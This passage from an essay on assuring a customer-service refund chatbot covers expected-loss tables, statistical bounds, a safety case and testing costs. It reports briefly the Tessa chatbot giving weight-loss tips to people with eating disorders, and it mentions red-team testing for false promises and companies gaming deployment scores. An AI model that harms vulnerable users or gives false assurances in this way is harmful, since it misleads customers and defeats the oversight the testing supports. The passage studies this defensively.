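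| Minor wrong detail | 1,000 | $5 | $5,000 |
| Wrong promise of a refund | 25 | $400 | $10,000 |
| Old refund policy stays in use for a week | 0.02 | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |

The last row assumes that about once every four years somebody forgets to remove an old policy from the document collection, and the assistant makes 2,500 wrong promises before anyone notices. On average, this costs more than the other 1,025 errors a month combined. An airline that ranked failures by frequency would work on the minor details, even though automatically checking each document's expiry date would save it more money. A random sample of conversations from an ordinary month would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

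The 0.02 is the weakest number in the table. If the airline has run its assistant for 12 months without such an incident, the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 22% a month. Using that limit in the table would raise the expected loss from $20,000 to about $220,000. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using upper limits to be cautious can backfire in later decisions. Here the limit is high only because 12 months is a short record, and an airline that used upper limits throughout would spend the most on the risks for which it had the least data. Winkler and colleagues recommend making an honest estimate from all the available information. For the airline, that includes how often staff have left outdated rules on its website.

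The table also omits customers' losses. In the earlier example of a screen with a 2% false alarm rate, customers who gave up valid claims lost about $40,000 a month, which is more than all three rows combined.

### A safety case for the refund assistant

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with the evidence for each step. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. Amer and colleagues ask anyone who makes such an assurance to separate what they have proved from what they have measured and what they merely expect. The airline's case could look like this:

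| Step | Evidence | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot pay money, change bookings or read other customers' records | Account permissions, checked at every release | Guaranteed, if the permissions are set correctly |
| Every refund amount it states matches the booking record | Code that recalculates the amount and blocks any other | Guaranteed, if the code and the record are correct |
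| Fewer than one ordinary conversation in 10,000 contains a false promise | Staff read 30,000 random conversations and found none | Measured |
| Customers with valid claims are paid as often as through staff | Random assignment to the assistant or to staff, with payment records | Measured |
| A skilled tester needs at least 40 hours to get a believable false promise | Five testers with the system prompt worked 40 hours each without success | Measured, for those testers |
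| Future conversations will resemble the ones tested | Weekly samples, and new tests after every change | Mostly expected |

The last step is the weakest, and the three measurements above all depend on it. Suppose the airline collected its 30,000 conversations in a quiet month, and only 600 were about cancelled flights. For those customers, the evidence shows only that the rate of false promises is below 0.5%. Then a snowstorm closes two airports, and 40,000 passengers with cancelled flights write in within a week. The test results are consistent with as many as 200 false promises to these passengers, although the airline had reported a rate below one in 10,000.

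More testing in quiet months would do little about this. The airline can test questions about cancelled flights separately, using simulated passengers and having staff read extra conversations about them. It can also set a limit on how far the mix of questions may shift before the assistant switches to pre-approved answers. The safety case should name the person who can switch the assistant off and the result that would require it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores an assistant must reach before it moves from a pilot to full service. They also warn that companies can game such scores, and that good scores are not sufficient evidence of safety.

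A safety case would also give the airline a record of its precautions, which it could use to defend itself against a negligence claim. But the document could hurt the airline if it listed a weakness that nobody then fixed.

### Whether this much proof costs too much

If reading a conversation takes three minutes and an employee costs $40 an hour, grading 30,000 conversations takes 1,500 hours and costs $60,000. The airline can afford that, but a shop with 1,000 conversations a month would have to read every one for two and a half years to reach that number, and by then it would have changed its model several times. Meanwhile, its customers would be waiting for replies from staff, who also make mistakes.

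Stanford Law School's *The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice's Broom* acknowledges that delay has drawbacks but argues that operators should test first, because an untested chatbot writes as fluently as a tested one and customers can't tell them apart. Its example is Tessa, a chatbot that an American eating disorders charity introduced in 2023 in place of its helpline staff. Within days, Tessa was giving weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders, and the charity shut it down. A few hundred test conversations might well have revealed a fault that appeared so quickly, so the example supports some testing before launch, but it doesn't establish that every operator needs 30,000 conversations.

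An operator can often get the same assurance by reading fewer answers, if it concentrates on those most likely to contain serious false promises. Suppose only 20,000 of the airline's 100,000 monthly answers mention money, and nearly all serious false promises are among them. A rate of one in 10,000 overall is then about one in 2,000 of those answers. Staff would have to read 6,000 of them, at a cost of $12,000, plus a smaller sample of the rest to check that assumption.

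The larger the possible loss from a wrong answer, the stronger the evidence should be. For questions about opening hours, an error rate below 1% may be good enough, and 300 conversations without an error would support that. An operator can also avoid some tests by changing the design. If a shop has its software display every refund amount and never lets the model write one, it doesn't need to measure how often the model gets amounts wrong.

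There is reason to demand more proof for a chatbot than for a new employee, because a chatbot that misunderstands the refund policy can repeat the mistake to everyone who asks, at any hour. An employee with the same misunderstanding misleads only the customers they serve, and colleagues may notice. Still, it is fair to complain that nobody demands this sort of proof for new employees, and the inspector general's visits suggest that organizations would benefit from testing their employees more than they do.

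The small shop will never have enough conversations to show that serious errors are rarer than one in 10,000 when a model writes freely about refunds. Its supplier's test results can't show this either, because they come from other policies and other customers. The shop can, however, decide who pays for the errors. If it publicly commits to honouring any believable promise its chatbot makes, up to $200, one such error can cost it no more than that, and a customer who relied on a promise within the limit gets her money.
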